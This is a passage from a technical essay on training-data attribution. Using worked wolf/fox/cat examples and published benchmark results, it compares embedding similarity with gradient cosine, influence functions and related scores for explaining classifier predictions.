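| C | wolf | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.92 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The effects are in units of the learning rate. For A, the effect on the wolf logit is $(0 - 0.45) \times 0.95 = -0.43$, and the effect on the fox logit is $(1 - 0.50) \times 0.95 = 0.48$.

Similarity ranks the photographs A, C, B, whichever class is being explained. Ranked by their effect on the wolf logit, the order is B, C, A, and A, the most similar photograph, is the only one of the three that lowers that logit. For the fox logit, the order is A, C, B, which happens to match the similarity ranking. If the network predicts wolf, the user therefore gets a list that would better explain a prediction of fox.

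The example shows three losses, which matter in different situations: the ranking is the same for every class, the score has no sign, and the score doesn't reflect how much the network still had to learn from each example.

### The same ranking for every class

Using one ranking for all classes does the most harm near a class boundary. If a network gives a photograph 51 percent for wolf and 49 percent for fox, a reader may want explanations for both classes, but similarity produces the same ranking of training examples for each. Nearby training examples are also likely to have mixed labels, and the network's predictions for many of them are uncertain, so their residuals differ in both direction and size.

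Far from a boundary, the neighbours tend to have the same label and similar probabilities. The quantity $[y_i = c] - p_{ic}$ is then nearly the same positive number for all of them, so multiplying the similarities by it barely changes their order. A similarity list and a list of one-step effects can therefore be almost identical.

"Why wolf and not fox?" is a question about the margin between the wolf and fox logits. Subtracting each photograph's effect on the fox logit from its effect on the wolf logit gives $-0.90$ for A, $+0.50$ for B and $+0.02$ for C. Photograph A has the largest effect on the margin, and it favours fox.

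A training photograph of a cat can also affect this margin. A training step on it lowers the wolf and fox logits in proportion to the probabilities the network gave those classes, so the margin changes by $(p_{i,\text{fox}} - p_{i,\text{wolf}})$ times the similarity. The photograph therefore raises the wolf logit relative to the fox logit if the network gave fox a higher probability than wolf, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

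### No sign

In many image networks, including a ResNet-50, the last embedding has no negative entries. Dot products and cosines between such embeddings can't be negative either, so a similarity score can't show that a training example is an opponent. The sign of the example's one-step effect at the output layer comes entirely from the residual.

Embeddings in language models can have negative entries, but they often point in broadly similar directions. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured the cosine between embeddings of different samples in two language models. The averages were 0.61 and 0.66, and the lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04. Tomihari proves that if no dot product between embeddings is negative, the output-layer part of an update always favours the word or word fragment the model was trained on, whatever text the model is later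 tested on.

In a classifier, too, a training step on a photograph labelled "fox" raises the fox logit for every test photograph whose embedding has a positive dot product with that of the training photograph, including photographs of deer or lorries. The label determines which logit increases, and similarity determines by how much.

The missing sign matters most when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the network predicts "wolf" for a test photograph of a fox. Photograph A pushed the prediction towards the right answer but was outweighed, while photograph B pushed it towards the error. A developer trying to correct the error would treat the two differently, but a similarity list presents both as reasons for "wolf".

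Hanawa and colleagues call it nonsensical to explain that an image is a cat because a similar image was a dog, and they expect users who see such explanations to start ignoring the model. An unsigned list invites this reading because it presents every example as a reason for the prediction. With a sign attached, the dog can show why the model was less sure of "cat".

### No weight for what the network still had to learn

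Photographs B and C have the same label, and C is more similar to the test photograph, but a training step on B raises the wolf logit about 29 times as much as a step on C. The network already gives C a 99 percent probability of being a wolf, so the loss on C is almost zero and a further step on it barely changes the weights.

The gradient cosine accounts for the class and the sign but not this weight. Suppose the network gives the test photograph 72 percent for wolf, 27 percent for fox and 1 percent for cat, and we explain "wolf". The gradient dot products are $-0.25$ for A, $+0.14$ for B and $+0.005$ for C. The cosines are $-0.94$, $+0.89$ and $+0.92$. C ranks above B again because the cosine divides by the length of the residual.

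The length of the residual helps find mislabelled training data. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is labelled "fox", and the network assigns it probabilities of 0.90 for wolf, 0.08 for fox and 0.02 for cat. Its residual is $(0.90, -0.92, 0.02)$, so at a similarity of 0.93, a training step on this photograph would lower the wolf logit of the test photograph by 0.84. A similarity score doesn't distinguish it from a correctly labelled wolf that is equally close to the test photograph.

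A common way to look for such errors is to score each training example against itself. With embeddings of length 1, the gradient dot product of the mislabelled wolf with itself is 1.66, compared with 0.0002 for photograph C. The embedding cosine and gradient cosine of any example with itself are both 1, so Yolcu and colleagues could not use the gradient cosine to detect mislabelled data. The gradient dot product can also miss a mislabelled example if the network has memorised the wrong label, because the residual is then small.

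Nguyen and colleagues tested error detection on text datasets after changing some of the labels at random. They compared the gradient of each training example with those of clean examples, class by class, and flagged the examples with the most harmful scores. When they flagged 15 percent or more of a dataset of sentence pairs, the gradient cosine was less accurate than methods that did not normalise the gradients. They attribute this to the cosine discarding the size of the gradients, which is large for mislabelled examples.

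#### Should well-learned examples count for less?

Two results support giving little weight to examples that the network has already learned. One is the decomposition of the logits by Yeh and colleagues. If the penalty on large weights is $\lambda\|W\|^2$ and the constants $b_c$ are left out, their condition of a zero gradient means that the output weights for class $c$ satisfy

$$w_c = \frac{1}{2\lambda n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl([y_i = c] - p_{ic}\bigr)\, h_i$$

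where $n$ is the number of training examples. Taking the dot product with $h$ gives one term per training example, and each term has the same form as the one-step effect above, with $1/(2\lambda n)$ in place of the learning rate. A training example with a residual of almost zero therefore contributes almost nothing to the finished weights, at least in a network that meets this condition.

The other comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which compares influence with plain similarity for a two-class logistic regression on images of the digits 1 and 7. The influence formula includes the factor $1 - p$ for each training example, where $p$ is the probability the model gives its label. When Koh and Liang removed this factor, many images with close to zero influence appeared to have a lot. In a separate ten-digit experiment, the full formula closely matched the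 results of removing images and retraining, so the factor appears to belong in an estimate of how removing an image would affect a model this simple.

Results from language models point the other way. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compute gradients with a different loss, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, called the negative log-odds. They show that

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

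so switching to this loss removes the factor $1-p$ and nothing else. In the three-photograph example, the effects on the wolf logit would become $-0.86$ for A, $+0.90$ for B and $+0.92$ for C.

They fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one test with 50 documents per fact, gradient dot products with the usual loss ranked 1 percent of the right documents in the top 50. Changing the loss for the training documents raised this to 35 percent, and counting only the ten highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document raised it to 100 percent. The new loss also helped in a test on separate data, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. For one gradient method, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8 to 40 percent.

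According to Yu and colleagues, the fine-tuned model is confident about the words that state the fact, so cross-entropy gives those words almost no gradient. A document can therefore have a small residual because it taught the model well. This is reason to doubt that a residual from the end of training measures what the model learned from an example, but it doesn't support using embedding similarity. The log-odds gradient still depends on the answer being explained and still has a sign. In the same experiments, ranking documents by the cosine between final-layer embeddings did poorly in every setting.

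### What a reader can supply from the labels

Embedding similarity loses less in practice than the three photographs suggest. Close embeddings give close logits, so the training examples nearest to the test input tend to get the same predicted class, and in an accurate network most of them also have that class as their label. A list for "wolf" will therefore consist mostly of wolves. (How often this holds is a matter for measurement, which the next section takes up.)

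There is also some theory behind this. Tomihari cites earlier work on neural collapse, a pattern in trained classifiers in which embeddings converge to their class average and line up with that class's output weights. As a network approaches this state, being close in latent space becomes nearly equivalent to having the same label.

A reader who sees the labels can also work out the missing sign. Unless $p_{ic}$ is exactly 0 or 1, $[y_i = c] - p_{ic}$ is positive if the training example has label $c$ and negative if it doesn't. The examples at the top of a similarity list normally have positive dot products with the test input, so the label gives the direction of the one-step effect on any logit. A reader shown A, C and B with the labels fox, wolf and wolf can conclude that A counts for "fox" and against "wolf", and that C and B do the opposite.

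The labels don't help to distinguish B from C, which requires the network's probabilities for the training examples. A display could easily include these probabilities, since the network computes them in the same pass as the embeddings.

Labels are also less reliable when the question is about a class's loss or probability rather than its logit. Suppose the network gives a test photograph 0.46 for wolf, 0.10 for fox and 0.44 for cat, and so predicts wolf. A nearby training photograph is labelled fox, but the network classifies it as cat, with probabilities $(0.05, 0.15, 0.80)$ in the same order. The residuals are $(-0.54, 0.10, 0.44)$ and $(0.05, -0.85, 0.80)$, with dot product $+0.24$. A small training step on the fox photograph would therefore make wolf more probable for the test photograph. The step lowers the wolf logit a little, but it lowers the logit of cat, the second most probable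 class, far more.

Koh and Liang found a more serious exception when they considered removing a training image instead of taking one more step on it. In their experiment with 1s and 7s, many of the images that harmed the prediction for a 7 were also 7s. After an image is removed, the weights shift to minimize the loss on the remaining images. The influence formula accounts for this shift by replacing $x^\top x_{\text{test}}$ with $x^\top H^{-1} x_{\text{test}}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss.

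A case with two input features shows how this can reverse the sign. Let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 0), \qquad x_{\text{test}} = (0.3, 1)$$

The plain dot product is $+0.3$, but $x^\top H^{-1} x_{\text{test}}$ is about $-3.2$. The two features usually occur together in this training set, but $x$ has only the first. Training on $x$ moves weight from the second feature to the first. This hurts the test input, which depends mostly on the second feature, even though the two examples have the same label.

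How much this counts against similarity depends on what the scores are for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires only that they reflect the model's own representation. Embedding similarity fully meets that standard, because the residual compares a prediction with a label and is not part of the representation. However, similarity does not fully explain why the network chose one class over another, and a reader who uses the labels to add signs to the scores is already looking for that explanation.

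### Earlier layers and earlier steps

The derivation above lets only the output weights change. In ordinary training, a step on an example also changes the earlier layers, and with them the embedding of the test input. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula by Ren and Sutherland that covers the whole network. To a first approximation, one step on $(x_i, y_i)$ changes the log-probabilities at $x$ by

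$$\Delta \log p(x) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\, r_i$$

The matrix $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ describes how similarly the logits of the two inputs depend on the parameters. The approximation is good only for small steps.

Tomihari splits $\mathcal{K}$ into a part from the output layer and a part from the layers below it:

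$$\mathcal{K} = (h^\top h_i)\, I \;+\; W J J_i^\top W^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $J$ and $J_i$ contain the derivatives of the two embeddings with respect to the parameters of the lower layers. The first part is embedding similarity, which is the same for every class. The second part can mix classes, so the label no longer guarantees the sign. For example, a step that raises the fox logit of a training photograph might also raise the wolf logit of the test photograph.

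The residual multiplies both parts, so if it is zero, the step changes nothing in any layer. Embedding similarity therefore leaves the residual out of the effect on the whole network, not just the effect on the output layer. Hanawa and colleagues checked the residual's role in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using randomly chosen training images from the test image's class and from other classes. They concluded that the cosine between residuals is essential to the gradient cosine in deep networks too.

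The derivation also describes one further step on a network that has finished training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) separates this one-step influence from accumulated influence, which builds up over all of training. Photograph C shows how much the two can differ. If the embeddings had been the same early in training, when the network gave each class a probability of one third, a step on C would have raised the wolf logit by $(1 - 0.33) \times 0.92 = 0.61$. After training, a step on C raises it by only 0.01. But the embeddings changed during training, so calculating C's accumulated influence would require the residuals and embeddings from every step in which the network trained on C.

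## Do the nearest examples belong to the predicted class?

The examples that a similarity score ranks highest may be labeled with the predicted class, even though the score doesn't use that class. Hanawa and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared 14 scores, nine based on similarity and five on gradients, using three tests.

### The three tests

The identical class test takes the top-ranked training example for each test input and checks whether its label is the class the network predicted. The concern that illogical explanations put users off a model comes from research on algorithm aversion, which found that people tend to ignore an algorithm once they have seen it make errors.

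For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly divided a dataset's classes between two new classes, A and B, so that the results wouldn't depend on any particular grouping. They trained a network to distinguish only A from B, then checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same original class as the test input. If cats and frogs both end up in A, for example, a frog has the same label as a cat but is a poor explanation of why the cat is an A.

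The network was not trained on the original class labels, so this test is fair only if the network still represents those classes. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the hidden activations in two dimensions and found fairly clear clusters for two of the datasets they checked, but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and a set of news headlines.

The model randomization test, which comes from earlier work on heatmaps for images, compares the rankings from a trained and an untrained network. A score fails if the two rankings are strongly correlated.

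Hanawa and colleagues treat the class and subclass tests as minimum requirements for plausibility, meaning that an explanation convinces its users. The randomization test is a minimum requirement for faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

The experiments used six datasets: MNIST and CIFAR-10 for images, TREC (questions sorted by type) and AG News (news headlines sorted by topic) for text, and two tables of measurements called Vehicle and Segment. They covered 13 combinations of dataset and model, with logistic regressions and neural networks as the models. Each test was repeated ten times, each time with a model trained on a random part of the data and a draw of 500 test inputs. The models were small by current standards, with at most 2.2 million parameters, and no training set in the final stage had more than 6,000 examples.

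### Average scores

| Score | Class test | Subclass test | Randomization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, last layer | 0.880 | 0.631 | passed |
| Cosine, last layer | 0.888 | 0.636 | passed |
| Dot product, last layer | 0.579 | 0.284 | failed |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 | failed |
| Cosine, raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 | failed |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 | passed |
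| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 | passed |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | passed |

With last-layer cosine, the top-ranked example had the predicted class for 89 percent of test inputs, close to the 88 percent that Yadav and Chaudhuri found on CIFAR-10. With gradient cosine, the top-ranked example almost always had the predicted class, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine for practical use.

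However, the rows average over different sets of models. A logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the hidden-layer rows cover only the seven neural networks, while the gradient cosine row also covers six logistic regressions. On the seven networks alone, gradient cosine averages 0.99 on the class test and 0.72 on the subclass test. All-layer cosine, which ignores the class, averages slightly higher on the subclass test, at 0.74.

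Users usually see several examples, so a stricter version of the class test requires all ten top-ranked examples to have the predicted class. Averaged over the seven networks, last-layer cosine passed for 64 percent of test inputs and gradient cosine for 93 percent.

The last-layer dot product and all the raw-input and all-layer scores failed the randomization test, a total of seven out of 14. The correlation was exactly 1 for raw inputs, about 0.8 for the combined hidden layers on MNIST, and 0.85 for the last-layer dot product on Vehicle.

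The pass mark was lenient enough that last-layer cosine and Euclidean distance passed with correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 on Segment, whereas gradient cosine stayed between −0.07 and 0.04 on every model. An untrained network already preserves much of the structure of its inputs, so a large part of the similarity ranking on Segment may reflect the data rather than what the network learned.

### Similarity and the accuracy of the network

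The averages hide large differences between networks:

| Data and network | Accuracy | Class: last-layer cosine | Class: gradient cosine | Subclass: last-layer cosine | Subclass: all-layer cosine | Subclass: gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
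| TREC, recurrent | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| AG News, recurrent | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle, fully connected | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Segment, fully connected | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

In six of the seven networks in the class test, the class score of last-layer cosine is within 0.06 of the network's accuracy. The two are probably related, because the nearest training examples tend to get the same prediction as the test input, but the class test checks their labels. If a network mistakes a training photograph of a fox for a wolf, the fox's embedding lies among those of the wolves, and the photograph counts as a failure whenever it ranks first for a test photograph that the network classifies as a wolf.

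MobileNetV2 is the exception, with a class score of 1.00 but an accuracy of only 0.89. It has about 180 times as many parameters as the small CIFAR-10 network and probably classified nearly all of its training images correctly, even though it made mistakes on new ones. In that case, the labels of the nearest training images would match the network's predictions for those images.

Similarity did as well as gradient cosine on the class test for MNIST, MobileNetV2 and Segment, the three networks where its neighbours' labels were most reliable. Its weak results came from networks that made many mistakes, which are also the networks whose predictions most need explaining.

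### Why influence functions scored lower than similarity

Influence functions scored far below cosine similarity on the class test, even though they use the predicted class and cosine similarity ignores it. They averaged 0.21 across the six neural networks for which Hanawa and colleagues computed them. Choosing training examples at random would give about 0.17 if all classes were equally common.

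The main cause is the length of the gradients. Influence functions, the gradient dot product and the embedding dot product can all be expressed as a dot product $\phi_{\text{test}}^\top \phi_i$. For the gradient dot product, $\phi$ is the loss gradient. For influence functions, it is the gradient multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. Suppose training example $i$ is the one that should rank first. Its dot product with the test input can't exceed the product of their lengths, so another example $j$ is certain to outrank it if

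$$\|\phi_i\| < \|\phi_j\| \cos(\phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_j)$$

If $\phi_j$ is 50 times as long as $\phi_i$, any cosine above 0.02 is enough, however well $i$ matches the test input.

Gradients can easily differ this much in length. At the output layer, the length of a gradient is $\|r\|\,\|h\|$, and training brings most residuals close to zero. Photograph C, the wolf that the network recognised with 99 percent probability, has a residual of length 0.014. The photograph labelled fox that the network classified as a cat has the residual $(0.05, -0.85, 0.80)$. Its length is 1.17, about 83 times that of photograph C's residual.

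Suppose the network gives a new test photograph 97 percent for wolf, 1 percent for fox and 2 percent for cat. With wolf as the explained class, its residual is $(-0.03, 0.01, 0.02)$. Let all embeddings have length 1, and let the test photograph have a similarity of 0.92 with C and only 0.30 with the fox:

| Training photograph | Label | Embedding similarity | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
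|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | wolf | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 0.70 |
| Misclassified fox | fox | 0.30 | 0.0018 | 0.04 |

The gradient dot product ranks the fox first, although the fox has the wrong label and doesn't look much like the test photograph. The fox's residual points only very slightly in the right direction, but it is long enough to give the fox the largest dot product. Dividing by the lengths puts the wolf first again.

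Hanawa and colleagues found that very few training images had extremely long gradients in the small CIFAR-10 network, but influence functions and the gradient dot product selected only those images as the most relevant. The same images appeared for many test images, whatever their class. The effect resembles that of hubs, but it comes from gradient length rather than closeness to the centre of the data.

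Long gradients make mislabelled training examples easy to find, but they also let those examples appear in explanations of unrelated predictions. In *DualView*, an earlier version of the DualXDA work, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) also computed influence functions for a network trained on MNIST. The influence functions scored 0.107 on the class test, where chance is 0.1. But when the researchers changed some training labels and used total influence to find them, the score was 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

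Normalising should solve the problem if length is the only cause. It does for the gradient dot product, where dividing by the gradients' lengths gives the gradient cosine and raised the class score on MobileNetV2 from 0.26 to 0.99. Normalising influence functions raised their average class score from 0.372 to 0.779.

On CIFAR-10, however, normalised influence functions remained close to chance. Normalising raised their score only from 0.10 to 0.12 for the small convolutional network and from 0.09 to 0.13 for logistic regression. Gradient cosine uses the same gradients and scored at least 0.99 on both models, so the remaining fault must lie in the curvature matrix or in how the researchers computed its inverse. Results for the Fisher kernel, which replaces this matrix with one built from the gradients, support this conclusion: normalising raised its score from 0.20 to 0.93 for the convolutional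 network.

Influence functions don't always fail on CIFAR-10. When Yolcu and colleagues computed them for the last layer of a ResNet-18, a larger image network, influence functions scored 0.835 on the class test without normalisation. They suspect that the number of parameters in the last layer explains the contrast with their MNIST result. The figures for influence functions therefore depend on the network and the approximation as much as on the method.

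A score that uses the predicted class can still rank examples from other classes highest, because a few long gradients can outweigh the information about direction. The direction of the residual alone can't identify the right subclass.

### Subclasses and neural collapse

On MobileNetV2, cosine similarity in the last layer always retrieved an example from the right class, but only 32 percent of the time from the right subclass. If the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are split evenly into two groups of five, a random image from the correct group would belong to the right subclass 20 percent of the time. Including the earlier hidden layers raised subclass accuracy to 71 percent, so those layers must distinguish the original classes much better than the last layer does.

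Other networks lose detail too, not just MobileNetV2. Averaged over the seven networks, cosine similarity in the last layer scored 0.64 on the subclass test, the same as cosine similarity between raw inputs.

Neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class shrink towards their average late in training, could explain this. If they reached that average, the last layer would not separate subclasses, so the most similar examples would always share the class but would share the subclass only by chance. MobileNetV2 comes fairly close to this pattern.

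Shrinking alone would not blur the subclasses, though. Write the embeddings of two examples in the same class as $h = \mu + \varepsilon d$ and $h_i = \mu + \varepsilon d_i$, where $\mu$ is the centre of the class. Their distance is

$$\|h - h_i\| = \varepsilon\,\|d - d_i\|$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ brings all examples in the class closer together by the same factor, so each keeps the same nearest neighbours within the class. Subclasses become harder to find only if the differences between them shrink more than other differences within the class, such as those due to lighting or background. This could well happen, because keeping cats and frogs apart does not improve the output of a network that only has to distinguish A from B.

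The evidence from the other networks is mixed. The MNIST network distinguished the two merged classes with 99 percent accuracy, so one would expect its embeddings to have collapsed a good deal, but last-layer cosine still found the right digit 89 percent of the time. The small CIFAR-10 network was only 84 percent accurate on the merged classes and its embeddings had probably collapsed less, but it did as badly on subclasses as MobileNetV2. The difficulty of the images seems to matter at least as much as the degree of collapse.

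Hanawa and colleagues show that the last layer, the usual choice for finding similar examples, can work poorly when the user wants an example from the same subclass within a broad class. Their results are compatible with neural collapse in MobileNetV2, but they can't show that it caused the low subclass score because they didn't measure how tightly the embeddings of each class clustered or track them during training.

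### A conflicting result for gradient cosine

Early follow-up work agreed with the 2020 findings on gradients. Yolcu and colleagues tested a related score that uses gradients of logits instead of gradients of the loss, and divides by the length of the training example's gradient. At the output layer, the gradient of the logit $s_c$ is $h$ for the weights of class $c$ and zero for all other weights. Before the division, the output layer therefore contributes

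$$[y_i = c]\; h^\top h_i$$

This is plain embedding similarity for training examples labelled with the explained class and zero for the rest. The earlier layers add terms that can be nonzero for any label.

On MNIST, this score reached 0.979 on the class test and 0.975 on the subclass test. On CIFAR-10, with a random projection to shorten the gradients, it reached 0.868 and 0.841. DualView, the forerunner of DualDA, got exactly the same class scores but only 0.663 on MNIST subclasses and 0.486 on CIFAR-10 subclasses. The exact ties suggest that something other than the methods limited the class scores. The evaluation may have compared the examples' labels with the test images' true classes, in which case the network's own mistakes would limit the scores.

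Yolcu and colleagues later compared nine methods in the journal article *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025). They computed the metrics with quanda, an open-source toolkit for evaluating attribution methods. Their hardest dataset contained photographs of 50 kinds of animal, so choosing at random would score about 0.02 on the class test.

DualDA had a perfect class score on this dataset. Three other methods did reasonably well: Representer Points (the decomposition by Yeh and colleagues), Arnoldi (an approximation of influence functions) and TracIn (which adds up gradient dot products from several points in training). Most of the rest, including gradient cosine, scored below 0.2. On the subclass test, DualDA scored between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on a setting that controls how many training examples get a non-zero score. It generally did better when more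 examples had non-zero scores.

A score below 0.2 is hard to reconcile with the 0.99 that gradient cosine achieved on MobileNetV2, but the studies differ in several ways that might explain the gap.

The difference in scoring rules is unlikely to be the cause. Yolcu and colleagues measured the share of the top five examples that had the predicted class, whereas Hanawa and colleagues' main test checked only the top example. But Hanawa and colleagues also ran a stricter test that required all of the top ten examples to have the predicted class, and gradient cosine still passed it for 92 percent of test inputs on MobileNetV2.

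A sign error would be more damaging, because it would put the strongest opponents at the top of the list. The published formula for gradient cosine has the correct sign, since a positive product of loss gradients means training on one example reduces the loss on the other. The formula for influence functions has an extra minus sign, which would rank opponents first if the code followed it. But Arnoldi, an influence method, was among the better performers, so the code probably doesn't match the formula.

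One other result hints at a sign problem. On the animal dataset, only the gradient dot product and gradient cosine had negative scores that outweighed their positive ones in total, although all methods were explaining the predicted class. A reversed sign could produce this pattern, but so could noise in scores whose positive and negative parts nearly cancel.

Random projection is a likely source of such noise. The researchers compressed each ResNet-50 gradient from millions of numbers to 128. This gives the cosine between two unrelated gradients a random error with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$. If the errors are independent, the largest among 30,000 training images would be about four times that, or 0.35. An unrelated image could then rank above any relevant image whose true cosine is well below 0.35. Hanawa and colleagues, whose networks were much smaller, did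 not use random projections in their gradient cosine.

TracIn's much higher score complicates both explanations, because its formula has the same sign and its gradients went through the same kind of projection. TracIn sums over several points in training, which may reduce the noise, and gradients from early in training contain more information about examples the network later learned well. Yolcu and colleagues did not test either idea, so the conflict remains unexplained. A direct check would be to compute the gradient cosine on the same network with no projection, or with a much larger projection.

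None of the nine methods used embedding similarity alone, so the comparison doesn't show how often the nearest neighbours had the right class among the 50 kinds of animal. Representer Points and DualDA both use last-layer embeddings, but they also use class-dependent weights, so their good results can't be credited to the embeddings alone.

### Passing the class test with a label filter

A score that selects a random training example from those with the predicted label would pass the class test perfectly. The selection would depend on the network only through its prediction and would contain no information about why the network made that prediction.

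Applying the same filter before ranking by last-layer cosine would raise its class score from 0.888 to 1 without changing the order of the remaining examples. Gradient cosine already includes something like a soft version of this filter, because its formula uses the training example's label through the residual. Its class score of 0.996 therefore largely reflects the formula. Last-layer cosine doesn't use the labels, so its class score of 0.888 is a finding about the networks.

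A filter can also remove useful information. If the nearest training example to a photograph classified as a wolf is a fox, the user learns that the photograph lies in a region where the classes mix, or that someone may have mislabelled the fox. The class test counts this as a failure. It would pass the four sentence pairs about colours that Rajani and colleagues found, because they all had the predicted label, even though they exposed a fault in the model's reasoning.

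The subclass test is harder to pass with a trick, because the scores are computed without the original classes. But it also measures whether an example resembles the input in a way people find sensible. If a network recognised both cats and frogs by their eyes, a frog might be a faithful explanation for a cat. Hanawa and colleagues considered a version of this objection and replied that not every user would see the connection, which is an argument about plausibility.

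One of their examples shows that an explanation can seem plausible without using the model. A network classified the headline "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds" as world news. The nearest training example by last-layer cosine was a headline about a hurricane approaching the Bahamas and Florida, labelled science and technology. The nearest by gradient cosine was a headline about a poll that put Bush two points ahead of Kerry, labelled world news, which is a much more convincing explanation. But the cosine between raw inputs, which depends only on the words, gave the same headline.

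## Does the prediction change when the most similar examples are removed?

The class and subclass tests check only which examples a method ranks first. To find out whether a prediction depended on those examples, researchers remove them from the training set, retrain the network and run it on the same test input. If the retrained network still gives a photograph a 72 percent probability of wolf after the photograph's 500 nearest neighbours are removed, the prediction didn't depend on them.

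The test needs a control, because retraining a network on the same data with a different random seed can change the predicted probability. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen examples shows how much change to expect anyway. The test also takes a lot of computation, since each test input has its own neighbours and so needs its own retrained network. Comparing eight methods on 50 test inputs, with two list lengths, takes 800 training runs.

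### Removing neighbours from text classifiers

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a test of this size on each of two BERT models. One classified sentences as positive or negative in sentiment, with 6,920 training examples and an accuracy of 90.6 percent. The other classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 10,000 training examples and an accuracy of 71.2 percent. For each test input, they removed the top 50 or top 500 training examples and measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell:

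| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Embedding dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
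| Normalised influence functions | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Representer Points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

On the sentiment task, removing 500 examples chosen by Euclidean distance lowered the probability by 0.540, and removing 500 chosen by influence functions lowered it by 0.526. The gap of 0.014 is smaller than the standard deviation of the random removals, which was about 0.02, so it doesn't show which method is better. On the inference task, the gradient dot product did clearly better than the best similarity score, lowering the probability by 0.446 compared with 0.306. But when only 50 examples were removed on that task, all three similarity scores did better than every other method.

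Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the similarity methods "surprisingly competitive", and the table supports this. However, the gradient methods in the table used only the last layer's gradients. Influence functions computed over the top five layers gave a similar ranking, but they did not test their effect on retraining.

Similarity is much faster than influence functions over five layers, but it saves very little time compared with the last-layer version it matched. The five-layer version took about five minutes per test input on a graphics card from 2015, or six days for the 1,821 test sentences. The last-layer version in the table took less than 0.01 seconds per input, so the whole test set would take under 20 seconds. Similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds per input, or about 0.2 seconds in total.

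The same researchers' word-overlap test gave a different result. The nearest neighbours by embedding cosine had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random examples. Influence functions and the gradient dot product both reached only 0.43. Gradient cosine, which ignores gradient length, reached 0.55, so the two low scores probably came from a few training examples with very long gradients. The test involved no retraining, so although it shows that the neighbours shared the trait that misled the model, it doesn't show that the model would have avoided the mistake without them.

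### How can different rankings have similar effects?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation between the similarity scores and the gradient scores, yet removing the top examples of either kind often did about equal damage. One reason is that the correlation depends on the whole ranking, while only the top examples were removed.

In the sentiment model, gradient cosine and embedding cosine can have the same top 500 training examples even when they rank the full training set differently. The model has two classes, so its last-layer gradient cosine is essentially the embedding cosine with the sign flipped for training examples of the other class. If gradient cosine is computed for the predicted class, its top 500 are therefore the 500 nearest neighbours with the predicted label. Suppose half of the training set has that label, and all of those examples are closer to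 the test input than any example from the other class. The two methods then have the same top 500, but their rank correlation is only 0.75 because gradient cosine reverses the order of the other half. If closeness were unrelated to the label, the correlation would be zero.

Comparing the two cosines therefore also tests what the class adds. On the sentiment task, removing the 500 most similar examples lowered the probability by 0.430 when they were chosen by embedding cosine and by 0.528 when they were chosen by gradient cosine. The main difference is that the gradient list leaves out neighbours with the other label, whose removal would tend to make the model more confident in its prediction. The advantage isn't consistent, since the gradient cosine did slightly worse than the embedding cosine on the inference task, which has three classes.

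Redundancy is another reason. On the sentiment task, removing the 50 nearest examples by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 at random. Removing the nearest 500, ten times as many, had about 19 times as much effect as removing the nearest 50. This would make sense if the model could learn the same thing from the remaining neighbours until most of them were gone. Two methods could then choose different examples from the same region, and removing either set would have a similar effect.

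A formula from Wang and colleagues shows how training on similar examples produces this redundancy. Let $g^*$ be the loss gradient of a training example when the model trains on it, with learning rate $\eta$. The example's influence on a test input is approximately the dot product of the test gradient with a vector $v^*$, where

$$v^* = \eta\, g^* - \eta \sum_{z\ \text{later}} (g_z^\top g^*)\, v_z$$

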